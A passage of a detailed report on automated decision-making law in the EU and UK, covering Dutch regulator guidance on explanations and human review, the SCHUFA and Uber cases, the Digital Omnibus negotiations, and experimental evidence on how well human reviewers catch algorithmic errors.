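Citing an Amsterdam court, the AP tells controllers to avoid the words "may", "could" and "possibly". PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports the AP's example of a bad explanation, telling a loan applicant that they "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". Telling them that the size of the loan was the most important factor would be better. The draft also describes a Finnish man who asked why a lender had automatically rejected him and learned that he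 would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. A reviewer who checked only whether the lender had his details right would have found nothing wrong.

According to the AP, no available technique can sufficiently explain the most opaque models, and asking a large language model to explain itself does not count, because the model cannot evaluate its own parameters. Controllers must therefore establish whether they can explain a system's decisions before they start using it. The AP follows the Court on trade secrets. A controller may limit an explanation to protect a real secret or to stop people from gaming the system, but not because of a general worry about commercial interests. The controller must still explain what it can and tell the person why the explanation is limited.

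### People who never ask

Review on request does not help people who do not know that they can ask for it, or that a system made the decision. The AP has documented the case of Jason, who had waited a long time for social housing without being invited to a viewing. He did not know there was a decision to contest until he requested his data and discovered that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him at the first stage.

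PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents did not know of the right to human intervention, in a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the AP commissioned in April 2025. The true figure may be higher. Some of those who recognised the right were probably guessing, since 37% of respondents believed in a right "not to be treated by a computer", which the survey had invented.

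The survey also asked respondents whether an organisation had ever made an adverse decision about them without being able to explain it. Of the 19% who answered yes, 44% had complained to the organisation, 5% had contacted the AP, and 39% had not complained at all. Of this last group, 31% did not know they could complain, 27% did not know where or how, and 18% saw no point. These figures are only a rough guide to the use of Article 22, since some of the decisions may have been human ones and a complaint is not necessarily a request for review. The sample also came from a citizens' panel, and only 15% of those invited completed the questionnaire.

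The UK's first safeguard partly answers this objection. If every automated refusal came with reasons and instructions for challenging it, far fewer people would be unaware of their rights, though those who see no point in complaining might still not do so. But the notice only reaches people whose controller accepts that it is carrying out ADM. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they used ADM in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" instead. Where that label is wrong because the human approves the output without properly considering it, the person affected is unlikely to be offered any of the four safeguards they are entitled to.

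The survey figures show who complained but not how many decisions changed as a result. The ICO wants controllers to monitor how often they reverse decisions, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. But the reversal rate can differ from the system's error rate. Suppose a bank's system refuses 10,000 people and 500 of those refusals are wrong. If 200 people ask for a review, including 60 of the 500, and the reviewers correct every mistake, they will reverse 30% of the decisions they review, although only 5% of all the refusals were wrong. The wrong refusals of the other 440 people will stand.

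A few requests can still help many people if the controller or a regulator looks for a common cause. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the AP investigated Uber after complaints from 171 French drivers. If most of the bank's 60 reversals involved debts that belonged to someone else, the bank could search its other refusals for the same error. The ICO's draft says controllers may need to fix the system, but it does not tell them to reopen the cases of people who never asked for a review.

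## How have courts, fines and lawmakers tested these definitions?

Some people took their challenges to automated decisions to a court or regulator. Judges then had to decide which company made the decision when one scored a person and another refused them, a question whose answer is mostly taken for granted in guidance on human reviewers.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses statistics to score how likely people are to repay their debts, and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman turned down by a lender asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

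The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025), a letter to the Dutch parliament from the state secretary (a junior minister) for justice and security, explains that this applies even when a human takes the final decision.

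The Court wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not have obtained a useful explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain its score, and the lender, which would have had to explain the refusal, generally did not know how the score was calculated.

A lender may still use a score as one factor among several, but it is unclear how much weight is too much. The state secretary's test is whether the outcome depends mainly on the score. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), a formal opinion to the Dutch government, describes a score that the bank almost always follows, which makes it decisive in practice.

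These versions can give different answers. A loan officer might refuse 98 of the 100 applicants with the lowest scores. Her decisions almost always match the score, which suggests that it was decisive. But if she read all the files first and found that those 98 already had more debt than they could repay, her refusals did not depend on the score. A bank could show this only if its officers decided some cases before seeing the score, as the AP later proposed in its guidance on human involvement.

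The ruling also creates a difficulty for credit agencies, because whether they are making automated decisions now depends on how their customers use the scores, which the agencies may be unable to observe. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that follows it but not at one that treats it as one factor among several.

The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, which settled the old dispute over whether people have to invoke it to be protected by it.

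### Tax returns under the Dutch regulator's advice

In April 2024, four months after the ruling, the Dutch state secretary for taxation asked the AP whether the automated selection of tax returns required new legislation. The AP replied in October with a 20-page opinion on how public bodies may automate decisions. It had not investigated the tax office, so it applied the law to the government's description of the process.

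The office runs every income tax return through a set of selection rules. A rule might pick out first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes. If a return triggers no rule, the system issues a tax assessment without human involvement. If it triggers one, it may go to an official.

The AP treats the selection as a decision in its own right, because it counts any choice a system makes that has consequences for an individual as a decision. It also regards everyone who goes through the rules as profiled. If the rules mark 1% of applications as risky, they give the other 99% a low-risk profile. But profiling is not unlawful in itself, and Article 22 applies only if the consequences are serious enough. The AP considers that extra questions, a longer wait for an assessment and a higher chance that the office will discover a mistake are normally not serious enough.

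The tax assessment itself has a legal effect because it obliges someone to pay. Dutch law lets public bodies automate such decisions unless they are based on profiling. The AP concludes that the law allows the automatic assessments, even though a profile determined which returns would skip the manual check. The profile does not affect the amount of tax, which comes from figures supplied by the taxpayer, an employer or a bank.

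This distinction is subtle but compatible with SCHUFA. A low credit score counts against the applicant in the lender's decision, whereas a low-risk profile does not change the assessment that follows from the taxpayer's own return.

When a return does go to an official, the AP requires the official to check whether the rule's assumption is true of that taxpayer. The assessment then falls outside Article 22, unless the official does not know precisely how the selection rule works. The AP's later draft guidance accepts that an assessor who lacks insight into an algorithm might redo the whole evaluation, but the 2024 opinion does not mention this alternative. The AP also rules out selection rules whose criteria nobody can properly examine, such as the weights in a neural network, because people could not effectively argue in court that such a rule discriminated against them.

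Where no specific law covers automated risk selection, the AP sets five conditions for using it:

- the public body has investigated the risk of discrimination and dealt with it;
- it checks periodically whether discrimination is occurring anyway;
- the person experiences no consequences of the selection until a human has been meaningfully involved;
- the selection does not automatically have other significant effects;
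- the person can find out about the selection.

The third condition puts human involvement after the system's decision but before its consequences, which is consistent with a ruling that a score can already be a decision. The fourth is meant to address harm that a correct tax assessment would not reveal. For example, someone might face a full check every year merely because the system once selected them, or the office might pass their risk label to other authorities. The AP considers such effects unlawful if they are significant and automatic, unless a specific law permits them.

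The AP also told the government that part of its legislation was invalid. The Dutch exemption for public bodies left each body to devise its own safeguards, but the GDPR requires the law itself to provide safeguards that bind the body. The AP said the government should disregard that clause and rely on other legislation. It thought the general Dutch act on administrative decisions, which entitles people to reasons and a way to object, would often be enough.

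In January 2025, an opposition MP, Ergin, asked whether the AP had interpreted the rules less strictly than the Court. The State Secretary for Justice and Security replied in a letter of 6 March that he saw no sign of this. He wrote that both the AP and the Court require more than the mere presence of a human, and that the AP had applied the Court's conclusions to Dutch practice without weakening them.

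He is probably right about the principles, but his letter does not discuss when an official who opens a file because of a risk flag is drawing strongly on that flag. The reasoning of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) suggests that the official still has something to decide if the flag indicates where to look but not how much tax is due. That is no longer true if the flag alone triggers an intrusive measure. The AP regards a home visit as a fully automated decision when the computer in effect decides who gets one and the official does not know how the rule works.

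### Symbolic involvement at Uber and Ola

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already considered reviewers who contribute very little, in a ruling on 4 April 2023. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola wanted their data and an explanation of the decisions algorithms had made about them. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, and said its staff had reviewed the cases first. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to show that the human contribution was much more than a purely symbolic act.

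The phrase closely resembles the Working Party's "token gesture", but the important point is that, after this ruling, a company that claims human involvement needs evidence of what its reviewers did. Drivers cannot see inside a company's fraud team, so they would nearly always lose if they had to prove that its staff never weighed the evidence.

The rulings also helped define what counts as a significant effect. As the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) summarises them, some of the decisions affected how much work drivers received and therefore their income. Others involved serious accusations that could lead to a report to the authorities or the loss of a taxi licence. It mattered that the companies made such decisions repeatedly, each with financial consequences. The AP infers that the test is whether this kind of decision can affect people significantly, not whether a particular decision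 did. Even a decision in a driver's favour can therefore fall under Article 22.

### The fine of €824,990,000

The AP's case against Uber began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, filed a collective complaint with the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of the 171 drivers. The association added to the complaint in 2021. The AP took the lead because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists two earlier fines in the same case: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU. The AP decided on the automated deactivations last, on 17 August 2026.

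The decision covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to inflate the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary block and, if they persisted, to a permanent one. The AP found that no human had taken part in these decisions and that drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. Uber has since ended the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board.

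Uber disputes much of this. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, quotes a company spokesperson who called the fine disproportionate and said Uber's policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension. Uber also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review.

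Some of these points do not address the AP's findings. Drivers can dispute a suspension only after it has been decided, so their right to do so cannot make the decision a human one. Human review before a permanent block for fraud is not relevant either, because the AP's findings on fraud concern temporary blocks. The short length of those blocks is more relevant, since a brief suspension might not affect a driver significantly. But the Amsterdam judges had given weight to lost income and to repetition, and the company's drivers earn nothing while they are blocked, so this argument is difficult for the company to make.

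The AP says computers sometimes imposed permanent blocks for low ratings, but Uber says it has never automated a permanent deactivation. If Uber can show on appeal that its staff handled these cases, the judges will have to decide whether the staff's involvement was meaningful. If the AP is right, that question does not arise, because no human was involved. The case may therefore do little to clarify what reviewers must do, despite the size of the fine, and the judges can decide it without settling whether a regulator may base a fine on its own guidance.

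Uber supports its claim that the fine is disproportionate by pointing out that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That works out to about €6.5 million per driver, but this figure is misleading because the count covers only one of the five years and leaves out drivers blocked for suspected fraud. The AP also calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025, not per driver.

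The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. Uber has appealed, and Sterling notes that courts often reduce or overturn such fines after years of proceedings. None of the money compensates the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them. The drivers had waited six years for the decision, about as long as the Austrian customer who wanted an explanation for his refused phone contract.

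### Officials who sign what a system recommends

SCHUFA does not bind the UK courts, and the safeguards in Article 22C do not apply once a human has been meaningfully involved. Public authorities have a *Tameside* duty to make reasonable inquiries, which Huq would extend to cover the AI system itself. That duty could partly fill this gap in protection.

The duty takes its name from Tameside, a council in the north of England that had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the next school year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original scheme, but the House of Lords ruled against him in 1976. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the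 right question and taken reasonable steps to find out what he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could select pupils without their help.

An official with an AI recommendation may be in a similar position. For example, a system might recommend that a housing officer reject a family's application. The officer checks the family's income and address and finds no mistakes, but does not know whether anyone has tested the system on families like this one. The officer knows the facts of the case but lacks information about the system, which influenced the decision most.

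How much an authority must find out depends on its powers and how far it relies on the system. Huq cites the 2019 Court of Appeal judgment in *Balajigari*, where the judges said that an authority with wide discretion has a greater need for the relevant information. But a court will intervene only if the missing information was so central that deciding without it was irrational.

Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq would keep the standard. He thinks that when an authority depends heavily on a system's output, the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision, so the existing test will require more inquiry without any change to the law. His solution is easier for a court to adopt, but it leaves authorities considerable discretion over how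 much to inquire. An authority that has read the supplier's accuracy figures might persuade a judge that a reasonable authority could have stopped there.

The argument has an advantage over the ICO's criteria, which concentrate on the individual reviewer, because the duty to inquire falls on the authority as a whole. Even a well-trained housing officer cannot test a model, but the council that bought it can test it or demand evidence from the supplier. However, the argument does not help someone refused by a private bank or employer.

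### The Commission's attempt to rewrite Article 22

While courts were interpreting Article 22, the European Commission proposed changing it in its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have since produced several drafts of their own.

| Text | Basic rule | Exception for contracts |
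|---|---|---|
| GDPR in force | People have the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions | Automation must be necessary for the contract |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Controllers may take solely automated decisions, but only in three cases | Automation can be necessary even if a human could have decided |
| Council draft, May 2026 | As in force | As in force, with the Commission's clarification moved to the preamble |

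The Commission's wording, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), changes the basic rule from "not unless" to "only if". This affects how judges deal with doubtful cases, even though both versions permit the same decisions when the three conditions stay the same. Courts usually interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and a company that relies on one has to justify it. If the article began by permitting automated decisions, companies could argue for a more generous reading. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

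The change to the contract exception would have mattered more in practice. Under the Commission's wording, the employer whose manager left 650 job applications unread would no longer lose its case merely because a human could have read them. It would still have to show that the automated sift was necessary for entering into a contract.

The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (who oversees the EU's own institutions), responded in a joint opinion adopted on 10 February 2026. In the accompanying EDPB press release, *Digital Omnibus*, they asked for clarifications that would make the changes to Article 22 "meaningful and legally sound". According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026), the regulators wanted the text to keep the prohibition in principle that the Court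 had confirmed, with exceptions under specific conditions.

The Council largely agreed with them. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure from the February draft. An explanatory note to the second draft, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), states explicitly that the compromise "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions", as several governments had demanded. The third draft, which the Council of the EU (2026) published in May, again gives people "the right not to be subject" to a solely automated decision.

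The May draft keeps a weaker version of the Commission's idea about contracts in Recital 38. Under this recital, a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could also be made without automation. If several automated methods would work equally well, the controller should choose the least intrusive. The employer with 650 unread applications could cite the recital, but its success would be less certain than under the Commission's version because recitals are not binding.

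Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, considers this a missed opportunity. He had supported the Omnibus as a way to settle questions that regulators had left open or answered too strictly, and he regards the clarification on contracts as the most useful part of the proposal on Article 22. He argues that the Council returned the question to the regulators by moving the clarification to a recital. He also objects that the draft would have the EDPB specify criteria for Article 22 decisions, although the GDPR already gives the board a similar task.

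Another recital in the May draft could matter more for human review: national authorities should ensure that their guidance does not contradict EDPB guidelines on the same subject, and update it if necessary. The AP's guidance on meaningful human involvement covers the same subject as the 2018 EU guidelines, in far more detail. The AP could presumably keep the additional detail, but it would have to revise anything that conflicted with a later EU text. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's May draft defines meaningful human involvement, so regulators and courts would still have to define it.

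The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the Council's approach to personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but does not mention Article 22. The Council's own documents show that it had dropped the Commission's rewording by the spring, though governments may have adjusted the details between May and October.

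The proposal is still under consideration because the European Parliament also has a say. Two of its committees share responsibility for the proposal, and when White wrote on 22 October, Parliament had not yet agreed a position. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only once it has. Until they agree on a new text, the current Article 22 continues to apply.

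## Does human review catch the errors it is meant to catch?

The guidance on human involvement assumes that a reviewer with authority, training and the relevant data will correct a system's mistakes. A bank can rarely test this on its own decisions, because it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Researchers can test it in experiments, where they know which outputs are wrong and can count how many the reviewers correct.

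Reviewers can fail in two ways. Automation bias makes them accept wrong outputs and, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains, leads to errors of both commission and omission. An official commits the first kind by pursuing an innocent taxpayer because a system flagged the return, and the second by passing a fraudulent return because the system did not flag it. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is sound. People often do this selectively, overruling the system when it contradicts what they already think. Regulators may find this harder to spot than rubber-stamping, because a reviewer who regularly overrules the system appears to be exercising judgement.

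### Recruiters and lenders with biased systems

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington had 528 people in the United States screen CVs for 16 occupations. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two white candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable.

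Participants did not significantly favour either group when they received no recommendations or balanced ones. They chose mostly white candidates for high-status jobs 90% of the time when a simulated AI recommended only white candidates for those jobs, and 9% of the time when it recommended only the other candidates. The researchers also tested a milder bias, which they had measured in three real language models, and found no significant difference between the AI's preferences and the participants' choices. Distrust offered limited protection, as even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI strongly favoured the other candidates.

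These participants were not obviously careless. The qualified candidates were so similar that using the recommendation to choose between them was not a mistake in any single case. The discrimination is visible only across many cases, and each participant saw four. A manager who conscientiously reviews one application at a time could therefore pass on a system's bias without making a decision that looks wrong.

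Professionals behaved differently in an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany in 2023, and each participant chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had already done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the participants' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

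One group decided without a system. Another had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on its system could lead them to discriminate.

That warning made no difference, as participants were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Even when a system gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following every recommendation. The advice still affected who got the job or loan. Participants without AI tended to favour women, those with the fair system showed no gender bias, and those with the generic system favoured men. The fair system did not remove the bias over nationality.

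The same people ignored much sound advice and let some of the discrimination into their decisions. They may have resisted more than the American participants because their applicants differed in quality, or because they had stated their own preferences before seeing any recommendation. Neither experiment can separate these explanations.

Gaudeul and colleagues built on earlier experiments about public-sector decisions, including one in which participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction. Those participants showed no automation bias, but they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. In the Commission's experiment, which involved professionals and real payments, participants' own preferences influenced their choices about as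 much with a system as without one.

### How many errors survive review

Whether review makes decisions more accurate depends on how often the system is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewers catch, and how many of its correct outputs they wrongly overturn. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors caught and *f* the share of correct outputs overturned, the error rate after review is:

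*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term covers the system's errors that survive, and the second covers the errors that reviewers add.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports both reviewer rates from an experiment. Community health workers in India, known as ASHAs, received advice from a chatbot on relatively clear-cut cases. They followed 84.7% of its correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones, so they rejected about 15% of the correct answers and about 41% of the incorrect ones.

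Suppose a bank's system makes 1,000 decisions to lend or refuse, and 100 of them are wrong. The table uses rounded rates and assumes that a reviewer who overturns a wrong decision always reaches the right one.

| Reviewers | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors that survive | Errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Similar to the health workers | 40% | 15% | 60 | 135 | 195 |
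| Much better at catching errors | 90% | 10% | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Reluctant to overturn anything sound | 40% | 2% | 60 | 18 | 78 |

Reviewers like the health workers would nearly double the number of errors, even though they can tell good advice from bad to some extent. The system makes nine correct decisions for every wrong one, so a modest rate of overturning correct decisions adds more errors than the reviewers remove. Review lowers the total only if the errors caught, *ec*, outnumber the correct decisions overturned, (1 − *e*)*f*, which becomes harder to achieve as the system gets more accurate. With the health workers' rates, the system would have to be wrong more than 27% of the time for review to help.

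However, this total treats all errors alike, and the people affected would not. Suppose all 1,000 decisions were refusals. Reviewers with the health workers' rates would grant loans to 40 people whom the system had wrongly refused and 135 whom it had rightly refused. The bank would make more bad decisions, but a regulator might still call the review a success because 40 fewer people would be wrongly refused. The bank would have a financial reason to discourage its officers from overturning refusals, and they would then correct fewer of the wrongful ones.

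The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors no matter how rare errors are. Experimenters usually include many errors, often in a third or half of all cases. A loan officer who sees an error in one of every fifty cases may well be less alert.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, questioned oversight rules before most of these experiments took place. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argued that such rules assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the rules may do harm, because a reviewer's presence makes a faulty system look legitimate and lets the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility for the results. Some respondents to the AP's draft later made much the same complaint. Green wanted agencies,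 before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

He has since also pointed to working conditions. In an article by Hindi (2025) in *Green*, he says that "oftentimes the human overseers are on a tight schedule" because they have so many cases to review.

The Commission's experiment supports him on discrimination. Participants could overrule a system they knew to be discriminatory, but it still affected their choices. In its own summary, the Commission concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

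How well people review automated advice seems to depend partly on how the system is presented. The chatbot experiment tested several versions of the chatbot with different social framings. Health workers followed 90% of the incorrect advice from ASHA-Friend-Bot but only 9.1% of it from Health-Dept-Bot, while still following 90.5% of the latter's correct advice. The estimates are imprecise, but a gap that wide is hard to explain if deference is a fixed human weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes automation bias as varying with the task, the interface and accountability. The European Data Protection Supervisor also warns in a checklist (EDPS, 2026) that the effectiveness of oversight "depends significantly on how it is designed and implemented in practice".

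Green's demand for evidence in advance therefore seems more useful than his general pessimism. An organisation could test its own reviewers, with its own screens and caseload, before relying on them.

### Authority, training and experience

Every regulator's test requires the reviewer to have authority. The participants in these experiments had it, since they were free to reject the recommendation, and many still followed wrong or biased advice. Reviewers need authority to correct errors, but authority alone does not ensure correct decisions.

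Authority is also more complicated at work than in the experiments, where nobody risked a reprimand. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) calls for operators who can act independently "without fear of repercussions". When Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of their participants, these professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

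The evidence on competence is mixed. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

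The physicians given the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This figure averages all six cases, so the loss on the three affected ones was probably larger. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so it matters little that ChatGPT-4o is now an old model. A more serious limitation is that every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

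Experience in the subject seems to help more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was right, all groups rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers got 19.8% right, moderately experienced readers 24.8%, and very experienced readers 45.5%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that those with more training were much less susceptible, though the sample is small.

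In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in hiring made a detectable difference. A radiologist can look at the image and see that the suggestion is wrong, but a recruiter with four similar CVs has no comparable way to check. Expertise may help reviewers catch errors only when the case contains evidence that could show the system is wrong. If so, the ICO's demand that reviewers be suitably qualified has stronger support in medicine than in recruitment.

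Training against prejudice has even less support. Wilson and colleagues' participants who took a test of unconscious associations before screening the CVs selected candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes for the job about 13% more often. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this was only a trend.

### Explanations and warnings

Explanations for reviewers who cannot see how a system works, which the ICO suggested in 2019, have had disappointing results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. The recruiters and bankers in the Commission's experiment could also see how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, including the marks the generic system deducted for being female.

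*Trusting the Tool* summarises research suggesting that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task. For example, if an explanation says that a loan was refused because of two missed payments, a loan officer can find out whose debts they were. She could not check a column of statistical weights as easily, because it only describes the score in more detail.

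Warnings about particular outputs look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians again assessed six cases, this time with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and accuracy rating based on evaluations by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9).

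The trial doesn't contradict the AP's warning that a red risk score can prejudice an assessor. The AP's red score casts suspicion on a person, while the traffic light told physicians how far to trust the advice. An organisation could use traffic-light ratings to direct its reviewers' attention to doubtful cases. Reviewers might then defer to the green ratings, which would be dangerous if the rating models missed the same errors as the original system.

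### Time and effort

The AP's emphasis on workload has some experimental support. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research showing that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under cognitive load. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, says that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify. This research doesn't establish how many cases a reviewer can handle in an hour, so the AP had good reason not to set a minimum time.

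In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Requiring participants to correct any figure they marked as wrong added only a little work, but it led them to make fewer corrections and accept more errors. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants' attitude to AI mattered more than any demographic characteristic. Those who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, so they were not simply rejecting everything.

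This finding matters for the records that regulators want organisations to keep. Suppose a bank's form requires a loan officer to write a justification whenever she departs from the score, but lets her confirm it with one click. Disagreeing then takes more work than agreeing. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that deferring to a system can be a rational response to such incentives, as well as a cognitive bias. The bank could reduce the incentive by requiring a short reason in both cases.

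### Deciding first, feedback and test cases

The AP proposes that assessors make some decisions before they see the algorithm's output. Psychologists call this kind of method cognitive forcing, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. However, *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated such methods lower than interfaces that demanded less effort. It is also unclear which version works best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several methods in AI-assisted writing and found few significant differences in over-reliance between them. If a bank used such a method on only a sample of applications to save time, it would protect only the applicants in that sample.

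Reviewers also need to learn when they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), students who received feedback after each conversation with an AI assistant adjusted their reliance to its record. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 144 students and no feedback, reliance did not change systematically with experience, although the students' stated opinions showed some awareness of the difference between assistants. The recruiters and bankers whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they lacked feedback on whether their own decisions, or the AI's, had been right.

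The AP's idea of planting false outputs could supply that feedback, because the organisation knows the correct answer. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends something similar for clinicians, who would practise on simulated cases with intentionally wrong recommendations. The students' results support this proposal only indirectly. The case for using planted errors to measure reviewers is stronger, since both trials with physicians relied on them. An organisation also needs test cases with correct outputs to measure how many sound decisions its reviewers overturn.

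Test cases would still miss the kind of bias that Wilson and colleagues studied, where each choice was defensible but the overall pattern was discriminatory. To find it, someone has to compare results across groups of applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the outcomes of AI-supported decisions and reviewing the overrides for bias. The ICO's five criteria describe one reviewer considering one decision, so an employer could meet all of them without comparing results across groups.

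## How does a regulator draft guidance and consult on it?

The ICO could still ask employers to compare results across groups, because its text is only a draft. It announced the work in June 2025 and had not published a final version by early December 2026. The ICO's *Technology* page, a schedule of guidance in development, describes the usual stages. Staff write a draft, normally consult the public on it, redraft it and publish the result. Consultation is optional at this level, and the ICO occasionally abandons a project.

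### From a strategy to a draft

The ICO made its plans while the Data (Use and Access) Bill was still going through Parliament. Biometric Update's *New AI and biometrics strategy launched by UK ICO* describes a strategy in which the ICO promised a statutory code of practice for organisations that develop or use AI. The ICO would first revise the guidance to fit the new Act and consult on it, then produce the code.

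The ICO soon fell behind its timetable. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the ICO would consult by autumn 2025. The target then moved to the end of 2025 and later to "Winter 2025/2026", according to Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth*. The draft appeared on 31 March 2026, nearly eight weeks after Articles 22A to 22D came into force, so organisations had to start applying the new law using guidance written for the old law.

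In the meantime, the ICO had audited AI recruitment tools and found that some let recruiters filter out candidates by protected characteristics, such as sex or race, and some guessed gender or ethnicity from names. It also commissioned public opinion research, in which participants wanted meaningful human oversight of hiring but had little idea how ADM worked.

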